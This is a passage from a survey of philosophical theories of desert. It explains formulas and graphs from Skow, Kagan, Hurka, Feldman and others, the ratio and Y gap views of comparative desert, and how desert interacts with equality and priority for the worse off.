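Skow does measure fit by proportion, but in a way that avoids some of these results. The following function reproduces the figures that Skarsaune calculates for Skow's view:

V = k × d × ln[(e/2)(1 + w/d)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718. The constant k, unrelated to Carlson's exponent, converts units of what is good for a person into units of what is good for the world, and equals 1 in the examples below. The factor e/2 makes the logarithm equal 1 when w = d, so a person who gets exactly what they deserve contributes d.

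The value of a little more welfare is d/(d + w) per unit. It is close to 1 for someone who has almost nothing, ½ for someone at their deserved level and ⅓ for someone with twice what they deserve. It never reaches zero, so more welfare is always better. Because this value depends only on the proportion w/d, the best division of a fixed total gives everyone the same proportion of what they deserve, so the people who deserve 8 and 4 get 4 and 2. Both of Carlson's conditions follow, and changing the unit of welfare does not affect the ranking.

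The function also does better than the rough proportional rule with (1, 100) and (0, 1). A very small benefit should still go to the second person. But a whole unit would bring that person up to what they deserve, and each further bit of benefit is worth less as they get closer to that point. The unit adds about 0.69 to the value of the world if it goes to them and 0.99 if it goes to the first person, who is 99 short of what they deserve.

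The table gives the value of six lives on each formula, with exponents of ½ and 2 for Carlson's.

| Life (w, d) | Product | Subtraction | Carlson | Quadratic example | Skow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0 | −10 | −90 | −5 | 3.1 |
| (5, 10) | 50 | 0 | −15 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| (10, 10) | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (20, 10) | 200 | 10 | 13.2 | 15 | 14.1 |
| (50, 10) | 500 | 10 | 16.3 | −30 | 21.0 |
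| (10, 20) | 200 | 0 | −80 | 5 | 14.2 |

Skow's function combines merit with fit. At (10, 10) and (10, 20), both people have welfare 10, but the second deserves more. The second life is worth 14.2 and the first 10, even though the second fits desert less well. With welfare held fixed, V always rises with d, so making someone less deserving is never an improvement in itself. Skarsaune shows that taking desert from one person and giving it to another can still be an improvement.

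The entry for (0, 10) is harder to accept. On Skow's function, a deserving person with no welfare makes the world better, and a more deserving one makes it better still. Skarsaune takes this as a sign that the function assigns some value to deservingness itself. Hurka thinks, more plausibly, that it is positively evil for a virtuous person to go without any reward. The difference doesn't matter when a choice affects only the welfare of a fixed group, because the same constant appears on both sides of the comparison, but it matters a great deal when a choice affects who will exist. Skow's function gives the life (1, 100) a value of about 32, compared with Feldman's −49, so adding up its values across populations of different sizes brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

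Skow meant the function to cover only people whose welfare and desert are both positive, and it can't simply be extended to everyone else. For someone who deserves −10 and has a welfare of 20, the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined in the real numbers. For someone who deserves zero, it requires division by zero. So the best-behaved of these formulas can't be used to judge whether the wicked should suffer.

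A further difficulty affects every function of w and d alone, because the value of a rise in desert seems to depend on its cause. Suppose Clara has 10 units of welfare, and the level she deserves rises from 10 to 20. If it rises because she has become kinder, the world seems better for the change, as the product formula and Skow's imply. But Feldman also counted need and bad luck among the things that make people deserving. Belardinelli (2020), in *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies*, objects that if need raises desert, the merit idea implausibly makes a life more valuable as its needs grow. If Clara deserves more because her needs have grown, the subtraction formula, Carlson's and the quadratic one give the better answer, that the world is now worse. Her life is (10, 20) in both cases, so a function of w and d alone must give it the same value whatever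 the cause.

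## Kagan's graphs of what one person deserves

Arrhenius's additive theory does not specify the exact shape of its fit term. Shelly Kagan explored the possible shapes in *The Geometry of Desert* (2012). Hurka counts 203 graphs in the book in his review, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*. The graphs for a single person represent noncomparative desert, which is what someone deserves regardless of what others have or deserve.

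### Reading a graph

*The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005), a lecture drawn from the unfinished book, explains the main graphs. The horizontal axis shows a person's welfare, and the vertical axis shows how good it is, from the standpoint of desert, that the person has that much. Each curve is for one degree of virtue, the usual placeholder for the desert base. The curve peaks at the welfare level the person deserves and falls on both sides, so Kagan calls it a mountain. A person on the western slope has less than they deserve, and a person on the eastern slope has more.

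The vertical axis shows only the value of desert. To find out how good an outcome is overall, we add the value of the welfare itself and of anything else that matters. Suppose a woman who deserves 10 units rises from 10 to 14, and her curve falls by 1. The change is worse in terms of desert, but she has 4 more units of welfare, so on balance the world is better by 3. The quadratic example function also has two parts, w for welfare and −0.05(w − d)² for desert. The desert part is a mountain whose peak touches the horizontal axis at d. Once we add w, the total is highest at d + 10.

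### From a straight line to a peak

Kagan starts with a simpler view. Amos and Boris are both in pain after a factory explosion, but there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither was at fault, we should flip a coin. If Boris caused the explosion through negligence, most people would give the dose to Amos. Kagan calls this principle "fault forfeits first", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The principle doesn't imply that Boris should go without if there is enough for both.

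A worse person may also have much more to gain. One way to allow for this is to multiply each person's gains by a number that is smaller the more they are at fault. If Tom's multiplier is 0.6 and Larry's is 0.8, then 15 units for Tom count as 9 and 10 units for Larry count as 8, so we should help Tom. On a graph, each person's multiplier is the slope of a straight line through the origin.

This view fails when someone is so vicious that their multiplier is negative. Kagan's example is Dorian, whose multiplier is −0.3. However much Dorian already suffers, every extra unit of suffering makes things better from the standpoint of desert. Kagan thinks that even people who believe in deserved suffering will reject this. Dorian's line must therefore turn down at some point as it goes left, toward greater suffering, and that point marks what he deserves.

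The argument shows only that lines with a negative slope need a peak. Kagan says he is inclined, "perhaps somewhat cynically", to think that people who deserve to be happy can also have more than is ideal. He mentions the alternative that a sufficiently virtuous person's curve levels off instead of dropping.

Hurka, in his paper on individualistic and holistic desert, also uses peaks, and suggests that they may be most compelling in legal punishment. Anyone who believes in retribution will agree that some punishments are too severe for the crime, such as execution for car theft. But Hurka doubts that any sentence is exactly optimal. For a given crime there may be a range, say from one to two years in prison, within which no sentence is better than any other.

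### Straight or curved sides

If the sides of a mountain are straight, each unit further from the peak lowers the value by the same amount. Kagan finds it more plausible that the sides get steeper further from the peak, which he calls curved desert, although he mostly draws straight sides for simplicity. Feit and Kershnar defend curved desert for people who have less than they deserve. In their example, A and B both deserve 10 units, but A has 8 and B has 2. Giving 2 more units to B seems clearly better than giving them to A, but with straight sides, desert would give us no reason to prefer B. On the quadratic example function, the desert part improves by 1.4 if B gets the units and by only 0.2 if A does.

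Curved sides raise more problems east of the peak. The blog post *Against Desert Part 3* objects that if the harm of excess grows ever faster while welfare adds value at a steady rate, an infinitely happy person would make the world infinitely bad. The quadratic example function has this result. But an eastern side can keep getting steeper without its slope ever reaching 1, in which case each further unit of welfare still improves the world overall. The post's second objection, that any mountain makes enormous happiness for a good person bad in one respect, is harder to avoid. Many people will deny that such happiness is bad in any respect, and they need the curve that levels off instead of a mountain.

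### Whether anyone can deserve to suffer

Kagan calls people "retributivists" if they think the sufficiently vicious deserve to suffer, and "moderates" if they think nobody does. Both can accept the principle that fault forfeits first, and both can draw mountain-shaped graphs, but they disagree about whether a peak can lie at a negative level of well-being. Moderates think the vicious deserve less than the virtuous, but never less than zero. In a thesis on desert, Wu also argues that some people can be more deserving than others even if no one can deserve to suffer.

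How much the moderate rules out depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Kagan uses it to measure how well a life goes overall, so a peak left of zero means that someone deserves a life worse than nothing. A moderate can then think that a thief deserves prison, as long as the thief's life remains worth living overall. Kagan also allows a version in which the axis measures only the reward or punishment someone receives. In that version, a ban on negative peaks would mean that no one deserves punishment.

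A moderate who draws mountains must also accept that people can deserve to lose welfare. If a man deserves 5 units and has 30, his curve is higher at 5 than at 30, so taking 25 units from him would be an improvement in terms of desert. His lost welfare may well outweigh that improvement, but the improvement is still a reason to make him worse off.

For retributivists there is a further question, which is whether deserved suffering makes the world better or only less bad. The answer depends on the height of the peaks. Kagan calls the line through all the peaks the skyline, and describes three versions:

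- On the *standard skyline*, every peak is at the same height above zero. It is a positive good when people get what they deserve, and equally good for everyone.
- On the *sea-level skyline*, every peak touches the horizontal axis. When people get what they deserve, this only removes something bad.
- On the *V-shaped skyline*, peaks are higher the further they are from zero in either direction. It matters more that people get what they deserve if they deserve great happiness or great suffering.

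Suppose a man deserves −10 and gets it. His welfare contributes −10 to the value of the world. If the standard skyline is at a height of 15, getting what he deserves adds 15, so the total is 5 and his life makes the world better. With a sea-level skyline the total is −10, and with a V-shaped skyline, where each peak's height equals its distance from zero, it is 0. A retributivist can therefore hold that the man deserves to suffer without holding that a world in which he suffers as he deserves is better than one in which he never existed.

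Hurka prefers higher peaks for people who deserve more. He argues that it would be better to give the ideal reward to a saint than to someone only slightly virtuous, and better to inflict deserved pain on Hitler than on someone slightly vicious. Peaks of equal height can also support these judgments. Suppose the saint deserves 50 units, the other person deserves 5, and both have nothing. If their mountains have the same height and straight sides with the same slope, rewarding the saint does ten times as much good, because the saint starts ten times as far from the peak. The height makes a difference only when a choice affects who exists or how virtuous they are. Hurka reports that Kagan leaves the question open in the book but expects most people to prefer peaks of equal height.

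### Bell motion

Suppose we must give either a saint or a sinner 10 units less than they deserve, and can give the other exactly what they deserve. Kagan thinks it is clearly better to shortchange the sinner. If we must instead give one of them 10 units too many, he thinks it is better to give them to the saint. If their mountains differed only in where the peaks are, neither choice would matter, so the saint's mountain must also have a steeper western slope and a gentler eastern slope than the sinner's. Kagan calls this *bell motion*, because the mountains swing around their peaks like a bell as we move from virtue to vice. He argues that it follows from fault forfeits first, since the less virtuous person should have lower priority for extra welfare whether or not they already have too much.

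For a very vicious person, the western slope is nearly flat. Hurka points out that it is therefore hardly bad, in terms of desert, if such a person suffers more than they deserve. Suppose a man deserves −50, his western slope is 0.1 and his eastern slope is 3. Punishing him 10 units too much loses 1 unit of desert value, while punishing him 10 units too little loses 30. Hurka expects many people to think the opposite, that being too harsh with a wrongdoer is more unjust than being too lenient.

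Kagan might reply that we are thinking of how bad the suffering is in itself. We can test this by adding the value of welfare. The excessive punishment now lowers the outcome's value by 1 + 10 = 11 and the lenient one lowers it by 30 − 10 = 20, so leniency is still worse. For a milder offender with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, excess lowers it by 5 + 10 = 15 and leniency by 15 − 10 = 5, so excess is worse. When the sides are straight, excess is worse overall only if the eastern slope exceeds the western slope by less than 2. The reply therefore works when bell motion is mild, but may fail for the most vicious people, whom the objection is about. It also doesn't help against someone who thinks that excess is worse as a matter of justice, which Hurka expects many people to say.

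Bell motion can't go on indefinitely, and Kagan (2012) discusses its logical limits in the chapter *Placing Peaks*. One limit is that the western slope can't become completely flat. If it did, suffering more than one deserved would be no worse than suffering exactly what one deserved, and there would no longer be a single peak.

### Hurka's proportional mountains

Hurka starts from an older idea, that the best way to divide a fixed amount of pleasure is in proportion to people's virtue. To get this result from the curves of separate individuals, the sides must be curved, and someone who is twice as virtuous must have a peak that is twice as far out and twice as high. All the mountains must also have the same shape, differing only in size. The following function, made up for illustration, has these properties:

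D(w, d) = |d| − 2(w − d)² / |d|

Here D is the value of desert alone, and |d| is the absolute value of d, which is not zero. For a virtuous person, the slope is 4(1 − w/d), which depends only on the fraction of the deserved level that the person has. If two people's slopes differ, moving a little welfare to the person with the higher slope improves the division. The best division therefore equalizes the slopes by giving everyone the same fraction of what they deserve.

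Someone who deserves 10 units and gets nothing has a D of −10, and someone who deserves 20 and gets nothing has a D of −20. This fits Hurka's view that it is positively evil when virtue goes unrewarded, and worse when the virtue is greater. The curves for vicious people are mirror images. Four units of pain have a value of 2.8 if the person deserves 10, but −5.6 if the person deserves 20, because the punishment is then far too light. Similarly, Hurka thinks six months in jail could be good as a punishment for car theft and evil as a punishment for murder.

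The table shows how much desert value is lost under this function and under bell motion when each of two virtuous people is 10 units away from what they deserve. For bell motion, the sides are assumed to be straight, with slopes of 1 on both sides for the person who deserves 20, and 1.5 to the west and 0.5 to the east for the person who deserves 50.

| Case | Loss with bell motion | Loss on the proportional function |
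|---|---|---|
| Deserves 20, gets 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deserves 50, gets 40 | 15 | 4 |
| Deserves 20, gets 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Deserves 50, gets 60 | 5 | 4 |

Both views imply that an excess is less bad when it goes to the more virtuous person. They disagree about shortfalls. With bell motion, 10 spare units should go to the person who already has 40, while on the proportional view they should go to the person who has only half of what they deserve. Hurka isn't sure which is more intuitive. Kagan's verdict is easiest to accept for a saint and a sinner, the pair he uses to argue for it. He expects a weaker version to hold for people closer in virtue, but if both are decent, the proportional answer seems better.

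The proportional view is also compatible with the common opinion about punishment. The function above treats excess and leniency as equally bad, but a different curve could make excess worse than leniency for every offender. On Hurka's own curves, the good of punishing someone who deserves it is always smaller than the evil of inflicting the same punishment on an innocent person. This gives legal systems a reason to care more about not punishing the innocent than about punishing all the guilty.

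### An explanation of the shapes

Kagan and Hurka mostly support their curves with judgments about cases. Feit and Kershnar try to explain the shapes of the curves with a theory of what desert is. They think people connect themselves to certain values through their autonomous choices, and that a certain level of welfare is a fitting response to someone who has done this. The connection is stronger when the person is more autonomous, and it then matters more that they get what they deserve.

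Their curves differ from Kagan's. For someone who deserves happiness, value keeps rising beyond the deserved level, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. For someone who deserves to suffer, value peaks at the deserved level but always stays below zero, so such a person can never add value to the world. Only the curve for someone who deserves nothing passes through the origin.

Part of the difference comes from the vertical axis, which in Feit and Kershnar's graphs shows the value of welfare after adjusting it for desert. If we add welfare to one of Kagan's mountains whose eastern slope is gentler than 1, the total also keeps rising past the peak. With a sea-level skyline, someone who deserves and gets −10 has a total below zero, as Feit and Kershnar want. But they also think that once a vicious person has more than he deserves, each further unit of happiness does less damage than the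 one before, while on curved desert it does more. They would accept a smooth "rainbow" curve instead if someone gave them a good reason.

Feit and Kershnar's theory supports the idea that something special happens at the deserved level, but it doesn't determine what. They recognise that a peak would make that level special, but answer that a sudden flattening does too. They choose the flattening for good people because they think it is better when a good person gets more than they deserve. The choice of shape depends mostly on that judgment, and someone who starts with Kagan's judgment could use the same theory to explain a mountain.

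### Whether the graphs raise new questions

Kagan presents his graphs as a way to discover important questions about desert that philosophers have neglected. One reviewer found few such questions in the part of the book about individuals. Philosophers had already asked whether it is worse to get too little or too much, and whether it matters more that very virtuous or very vicious people get what they deserve. The reviewer also complained that Kagan often draws several possibilities without choosing between them, and that exact points and lines hide how vague desert is.

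Hurka came to the opposite conclusion. He argues that finishing a graph often means deciding exactly where a line goes, which can reveal a moral choice one would otherwise have missed. He calls the question of which side should be steeper "novel", although the other reviewer thought it familiar. The reviewer for the library magazine Choice, in *Review Of "The Geometry Of Desert" By S. Kagan* (2013), also thought the book opened up new lines of inquiry.

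The earlier formulas give Hurka's view some support. Carlson's 1997 formula treats shortfalls and surpluses differently, so the question of which is worse was not new. But the formula is the same for everyone, so it cannot represent Kagan's suggestion that the answer changes with a person's virtue. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A mountain with a flat top could represent Hurka's band of equally good sentences, but Kagan works almost entirely with exact peaks.

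## What people deserve relative to one another

Suppose Carol and Dan are equally virtuous and each deserves 20 units of welfare. Carol has 20, Dan has 30, and nobody can change how well off Dan is. On Kagan's graphs for individuals, desert gives us a reason not to raise Carol to 30, since she is already at her peak and would then have too much. But many people feel that desert also gives us a reason to raise her, because she is as good a person as Dan and is doing worse. Philosophers use the term *comparative desert* for how a person should fare relative to others, given how deserving each is. Unlike equality as such, it calls for unequal shares when people are unequally deserving.

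Kagan gives a sharper case, in which Bertha is far more virtuous than Alfred and has exactly what she deserves, while Alfred has more than either of them deserves. Kagan thinks there is some reason to move Bertha past Alfred, even though she would then have more than she deserves. He accepts that noncomparative desert counts against the move and may outweigh the reason for it.

The pattern of punishment across people also seems to matter. *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert* (2013) describes a case in which God sends Adam to burn in Hell but largely spares Eve, whose record is identical. God tells Adam that he got what he deserved and has no reason to complain. God's reply is hard to rebut, yet the arrangement still looks unfair. Hurka finds the same thought in American arguments against the death penalty. In 1972 Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a law exempting people who earned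 over $50,000 from execution would plainly be struck down. Everyone executed under such a law might deserve it, so the objection must be to the pattern of who is executed and who is spared.

Hurka concludes that "levelling down", which here means sparing the poor murderers as well, can be an improvement in one respect. The legal scholar David Dolinko objected that this argument would justify abolishing punishment altogether. If courts replaced execution with 25 years in prison, they would probably discriminate again and give favoured defendants 20, so everyone should get 20, and so on down to nothing. Hurka answers that each further cut loses more value than the last. Suppose 25 years is the deserved sentence, the loss is 0.05 times the square of the shortfall in years, and removing a disparity is worth 3. The cut to 20 years loses 1.25, so it is worth making. The next cut, to 15, loses another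 3.75, which is more than the 3 gained by removing the disparity.

### The ratio view

The oldest account of the right pattern comes from Aristotle, who held that justice in distribution is a kind of proportion. What A gets should stand to what B gets as A's merit stands to B's. Kagan (2012), in *The Ratio View*, a chapter of his book, calls this the most widely accepted candidate for a comparative principle. If the level people deserve is itself proportional to their virtue, the view says that

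w(A) / w(B) = d(A) / d(B)

Someone who deserves 20 should therefore have twice as much as someone who deserves 10. Levels of 6 and 3 satisfy the view, and so do 300 and 150. To share out a fixed total, we divide each person's desert by the sum of everyone's desert and give them that fraction of the total.

Kagan rejects the view because of what it implies when well-being is near or below zero. If A is twice as virtuous as B, and B is suffering 10 units of pain that nobody can relieve, then keeping the ratio would require A, the better person, to suffer 20 units.

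The ratio view has a different problem when someone deserves zero. Suppose A deserves 0 and has 0, while B deserves 10. A should then have 0 units for every 10 that B has, which is true however much B has. The ratio view is therefore satisfied whether B has 10, a million or even −50.

In Kagan's last case, a vicious person, A, suffers too little. A deserves −10 but is at −5, and a good person, B, deserves 20. The required ratio is two units of happiness for B to each unit of suffering for A, so B should have 10. Kagan calls it absurd that B should get half of what she deserves because A suffers less than he deserves.

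Hurka has tried to repair the view, mainly by proposing that there is a worst division as well as a best one. On a graph with A's welfare on one axis and B's on the other, the proportional divisions, which are best, lie on a ray from the origin. If A is twice as virtuous as B, this ray runs through the point where A has 2 and B has 1. The worst divisions lie on the opposite ray, where A suffers twice as much as B. Hurka suggests giving the best divisions a value of 5 and the worst −10, with the rest in between according to their angle from the best ray.

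This deals with the first objection, since the division Kagan thought would count as good on the ratio view now gets the lowest possible score. If value falls steadily with the angle and B is stuck at −10, the score is −10 with A at −20, about −4.7 with A at 0 and about −1 with A at 10. But the score keeps rising towards 2.8 however happy A becomes, so the repaired view sets no limit on how far A should be ahead. It also solves only half of the problem with zero: putting B at −50 now scores badly, but putting B at 10 or at a million still scores the same, because both lie on the same ray.

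Hurka suggests that a ratio view need not specify a best division when A is vicious and B is virtuous. He asks whether anyone thinks we should proportion Nelson Mandela's happiness to Idi Amin's suffering. This gives up what Kagan calls optimism, the assumption that whatever one person has, some level for the other would satisfy comparative desert perfectly. It also departs from Hurka's own earlier paper, where he drew a proportional ray for mixed pairs too. The change seems reasonable, but the view then offers no guidance on comparing saints with sinners, where desert matters most to many people.

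Belardinelli proposes a more drastic repair: measure welfare and desert on a scale that has only positive numbers. Lives not worth living would get numbers below some threshold, and the scale would approach zero without reaching it. Kagan considered such a scale and found it counterintuitive. Belardinelli answers several of his complaints but leaves open how to construct the scale. This choice matters a lot because changing the scale changes the ratios. Suppose we relabel each welfare level w as 2 to the power w. Every level is now positive, and there is no worst one. But equal ratios on the new scale are equal differences on the old one, so someone who deserves 10 units more than someone else on the old scale should always have 10 units more. This avoids Kagan's cases, but it gives up proportion in the ordinary sense.

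### The Y gap view

Kagan's own proposal compares how far the desert value of each person's situation falls below its value at their peak. He calls this drop the Y gap because his graphs show it along the vertical, or Y, axis. On the *Y gap view*, comparative desert is perfectly satisfied when everyone's Y gap is the same size and everyone has missed their peak in the same direction. Without the condition about direction, it could be perfectly satisfied even when one person has too much and another has too little.

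In *Similar Offense*, the next chapter of the book, Kagan (2012) applies the view to the cases that caused problems for the ratio view. If A deserves 0 and has 0, A has lost nothing, so B should also lose nothing and have exactly the 10 she deserves. If A deserves −10 and is at −5, A has too much, so B should also have more than the 20 she deserves. If the slopes are straight and equally steep, she should have 25.

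This view also handles the case of unalterable pain better. Suppose B deserves 10 and is at −10, and A deserves 20. If their slopes are equal, A should also be 20 units short, at 0. Comparative desert no longer gives a reason to make A suffer, but it still gives some reason to take away all of A's happiness. Kagan can reply that this is only one consideration among several.

Hurka's main objection is about proportion. Suppose A deserves 10 but has 5, which we cannot change, and B, who is five times as virtuous, deserves 50. If their slopes are straight and equally steep, B should also be 5 units short, at 45. A then has half of what she deserves and B has 90 per cent, so B has nine times as much happiness as A although she is only five times as virtuous. Bell motion makes the difference larger. If B's slope below the peak is twice as steep as A's, B should have 47.5.

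Hurka also objects that comparative desert now depends on every detail of the individual curves. For the vicious man at −5, if his slope above the peak is 1.5 and the good woman's is 0.5, she should have 35 instead of 25. It seems odd that a claim about how two people compare should shift so much with the slopes of their curves.

The Y gap view makes no sense for anyone who thinks people deserve things only relative to others, because there are no peaks to measure from. Hurka thinks wages are like this. If a poor economy and a rich one both pay people in proportion to their contribution and effort, and the people in both are equally happy, he sees no difference in desert between them. When one star athlete gets a large raise, others of the same ability demand one too, although none of them had complained that the old salaries were undeserved. This is some reason to keep a ratio view for pay,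 where negative numbers rarely arise, whatever view we take of happiness and virtue.

### Ten units for two people

The two views also disagree in a case without negative numbers. Suppose A deserves 15 units, B deserves 5, and only 10 exist.

On the ratio view, A should get three quarters of the total because A deserves 15 of the combined 20. That gives A 7.5 and B 2.5, half of what each deserves. On the Y gap view with straight, equally steep slopes, A and B should fall short of what they deserve by the same amount. Together they are 10 units short, so each goes 5 short, leaving A with 10 and B with nothing.

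Requiring equal gaps looks worse when there is less to distribute. If there are only 8 units, the combined shortfall is 12, so each person should be 6 short. A then gets 9 and B gets −1, so B, who deserves to be happy, would have to suffer a little to make A better off. The ratio view gives them 6 and 2. But B's loss is small in absolute terms because B never deserved much, and someone who thinks a missing unit matters equally whoever lacks it will not be persuaded by comparing percentages.

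The table compares these answers with those of theories that value each life separately and add up the results. "Proportional mountains" are the curves of the function that illustrated Hurka's noncomparative view.

| Theory | Compares people directly? | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio view | Yes | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Y gap view, equal straight slopes | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Y gap view, proportional mountains | Yes | 8.7 | 1.3 |
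| Equal straight slopes | No | No single answer | No single answer |
| Quadratic example function | No | 10 | 0 |
| Proportional mountains | No | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Skow's function | No | 7.5 | 2.5 |

If both people's curves rise in straight lines with the same slope and there is no comparative principle, every division that gives neither person more than they deserve is equally good, as on the subtraction formula. If the curves bend, one division is best. Belardinelli shows that if everyone has the same bent curve, shifted sideways to the level they deserve, the best division leaves everyone equally far from what they deserve. For the best division to be proportional, the curve's shape must change with the level deserved, as in Skow's function.

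The best division is 7.5 and 2.5 according to the proportional mountains alone, but 8.7 and 1.3 according to the Y gap view applied to the same curves. Kagan's two kinds of desert can therefore conflict even over how to divide a fixed total. Hurka also objects to this, because he thinks they should conflict only when the total itself can change.

### Whether comparative desert is a separate value

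Arrhenius doubts that we need a comparative principle. His additive theory is based only on individual lives, yet it ranks an equal split between equally deserving people above an unequal one, and it ranks giving everyone exactly what they deserve highest when the total allows it. It doesn't settle how to divide the total between A and B, because its principles compare only people who deserve the same amount. Arrhenius expects that some further individual principle could at least guarantee the more deserving person the larger share. The table supports this and also shows that individual formulas can give exact shares, either 7.5 and 2.5 or 10 and 0. Cases with a fixed total therefore give us no reason to add a separate comparative value.

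Cases like Carol and Dan's are different, because raising Carol's welfare takes nothing from anyone. Arrhenius argues, on grounds of simplicity, that we should drop any value that never changes which outcome is better overall. If more welfare for someone is always an improvement, as he believes, then raising Carol's welfare is already better and lowering Dan's is already worse, and comparative desert doesn't change either verdict. For retributivists, who reject that belief, he describes two criminals, one who has escaped to a life of luxury in the Caribbean and one who is in prison on too light a sentence. Comparative desert gives us a reason to free the prisoner and send him to the Caribbean with a million dollars, which Arrhenius thinks will appall retributivists.

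They may well be, but many people reason similarly about the death penalty, thinking that if rich murderers escape execution, poor ones should too. One difference is that the state chooses whom to spare, as God does with Adam and Eve, while the man in the Caribbean simply got away. Hurka allows that we may object more to disparities the state causes than to those it permits. If that explains our reactions, the examples from punishment are better evidence for a duty to treat people even-handedly than for the idea that uneven patterns make the world worse.

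Arrhenius's argument from simplicity has a gap, however. His principle about welfare settles only choices in which someone gains and nobody loses. Suppose two people each deserve 10, and we can give them either 8 each or 7 and 10. On the quadratic example function, the unequal option is better by 0.95. Now add a thousand equally deserving people who will stay at 8 either way. In a theory that adds up the value of each life separately, they make no difference to the choice. On a comparative view, they strengthen the case for 8 each. If each unit by which either of the two departs from the common level reduces the outcome's value by half a unit, the unequal option loses 1.5 and becomes worse than 8 each. Giving either person more welfare without taking any from the other would still improve the outcome.

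Someone who thinks the thousand others should count needs comparative desert as a separate value. Arrhenius describes a way to fit it into an additive theory by treating having less than an equally deserving person as a bad feature of the worse-off person's own life. Belardinelli objects that this turns a relation between people into a fact about one of them. This approach also requires more information, since a person's own welfare and desert levels would no longer be enough to determine the value of that person's life.

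## Desert alongside welfare, equality and priority for the worse off

Desert may be only one of several values used to rank outcomes. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians think a gain of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Both views favour helping the badly off, which can conflict with desert when the badly off have done wrong. In philosopher Larry Temkin's example, a criminal named John avoids capture, but a falling tree limb injures him and leaves him worse off than law-abiding Mary. Temkin, himself an egalitarian, thinks egalitarians needn't object to this inequality.

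Malcai and Segev (2024), in *The Imperialism of Desert*, distinguish two positions on such cases. For a *pluralist*, the fact that John is worse off than Mary gives us some reason to help him, which we have to weigh against what he deserves. For a *monist*, wherever desert applies, it removes the other consideration, so equality gives us no reason to help John. Someone can be a monist about some values, such as equality, and a pluralist about others, such as welfare.

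Hardly anyone thinks desert is all that matters, so pluralism seems obviously right in the abstract, but it is less clearly right in particular cases. Suppose two workers do the same job with the same effort per hour, one for 100 hours in a month and the other for 200, and both get what they deserve. If equality were a separate value, the first worker could admit that he has what he deserves and still ask for more because his colleague has more. That request seems misguided. Retributivists usually call themselves pluralists, but Malcai and Segev observe that retributivists don't seem to count a murderer's own loss of welfare as something bad about deserved punishment.

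Luck egalitarians object only to inequalities for which people are not responsible. Their view differs from monism about desert, though the two can sound alike, because responsibility for an outcome, unlike desert, does not depend on moral worth (Hausman 2014). A woman who burns her hands pulling a stranger from a fire chose to take the risk and may be responsible for the result, but she doesn't deserve the burns.

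### Twin Peaks

Kagan argues that anyone who accepts desert should give up equality and priority as separate values. He first notes that desert can explain many judgments that seem to support them. If two people are equally virtuous and both have less than they deserve, the worse-off person is further below what they deserve, so desert also favours helping that person. To tell which value explains our judgments, we need a case in which desert and equality support different outcomes.

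In the case Kagan calls Twin Peaks, a sinner has more than he deserves and a saint has less than she deserves, but the saint is still better off. We can give a fixed benefit to either of them. Equality and priority favour the sinner. Kagan thinks that we should help the saint and that there is no reason at all to prefer the sinner.

Feldman replied in 2003 with a theory that adds two totals: welfare adjusted for desert, and total welfare multiplied by a factor that equals 1 under perfect equality and falls towards 0 as inequality grows. In *Should Desert Replace Equality?*, Weber goes through Feldman's figures for a case in which one unit of welfare can go to either a sinner who deserves −5 and has −3 or a saint who deserves 10 and has 8.

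| | Sinner gets the unit | Saint gets the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of sinner and saint | −2 and 8 | −3 and 9 |
| Desert-adjusted welfare | 0 + 16.5 = 16.5 | 0 + 19 = 19 |
| Equality-adjusted welfare | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Value of the outcome | 18.9 | 20.8 |

The saint gets the unit, as Kagan wants. Weber objects that Feldman has matched Kagan's verdict but not his reason for it, because equality still favours the sinner by 0.6 and is outweighed. He also complains that Feldman can choose numbers to make the theory produce almost any result. The equality part also goes wrong when total welfare is negative. If the total is −10, perfect equality scores −10 and extreme inequality, with a factor of 0.1, scores −1, so the formula ranks inequality above equality among people who are suffering.

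A more modest egalitarian could say that equality counts only when desert does not oppose it. Kagan tests this with a second case, in which the sinner deserves 0 and has −2, while the saint deserves 10 and has 8. Both fall short by 2, so if desert is neutral between them, equality should now favour the sinner, but Kagan thinks the sinner's claim is still no stronger. Weber agrees about saints and sinners, but not about two ordinary people, one slightly more virtuous than the other. He suggests that the worse-off person's claim weakens gradually as the difference in desert grows, and disappears by the time one is a sinner and the other a saint. So when two ordinary people fall equally short of what they deserve, Weber would help the worse-off one, while Kagan thinks that person's claim is no stronger.

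Weber also considers a theory on which people should share the effects of luck equally. If luck is the only reason people get more or less than they deserve, equal sharing leaves everyone the same amount above or below what they deserve. The quadratic example function divides a fixed total in the same way, so in such cases the two theories differ only in how they explain the division.

Desert and the equal sharing of luck can favour different distributions when people's welfare depends on something besides luck. Suppose a sinner deserves 0 and has 2 through good luck. A saint deserves 10 but has neglected her own interests, and would have only 4 if good luck had not raised her to 8. If there are 2 more units to give, sharing luck equally means giving them to the sinner, so that each has had 4 units of good luck. Desert favours giving them to the saint, because she has less than she deserves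 and the sinner already has more.

### From equality to welfare itself

Malcai and Segev think Kagan's argument proves more than he intended. On a view called sufficiency, inequality matters only when the worse-off person is below a threshold of having enough. Suppose a sinner is just below the threshold but has more than he deserves, while a saint is above it but has much less than she deserves. If there is no reason to favour the sinner in Twin Peaks, it is hard to see why being below the threshold should create one. One reply is that we should help a sinner who is in misery, but a monist can agree by holding that nobody deserves to be that miserable.

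Malcai and Segev then extend the argument to welfare, which Kagan keeps as a separate value. Suppose a saint and a sinner are equally well off, with less than the saint deserves and more than the sinner deserves, and the sinner would gain slightly more from some resource. It again seems odd to count the sinner's larger gain in his favour. They add that weak versions of priority are nearly the same as counting welfare, so an argument against every version of priority should also apply to welfare. Kagan has a reply to this second point, which is that he rejects only the extra weight prioritarians give to the worse off, and this weight is close to zero in the weakest versions.

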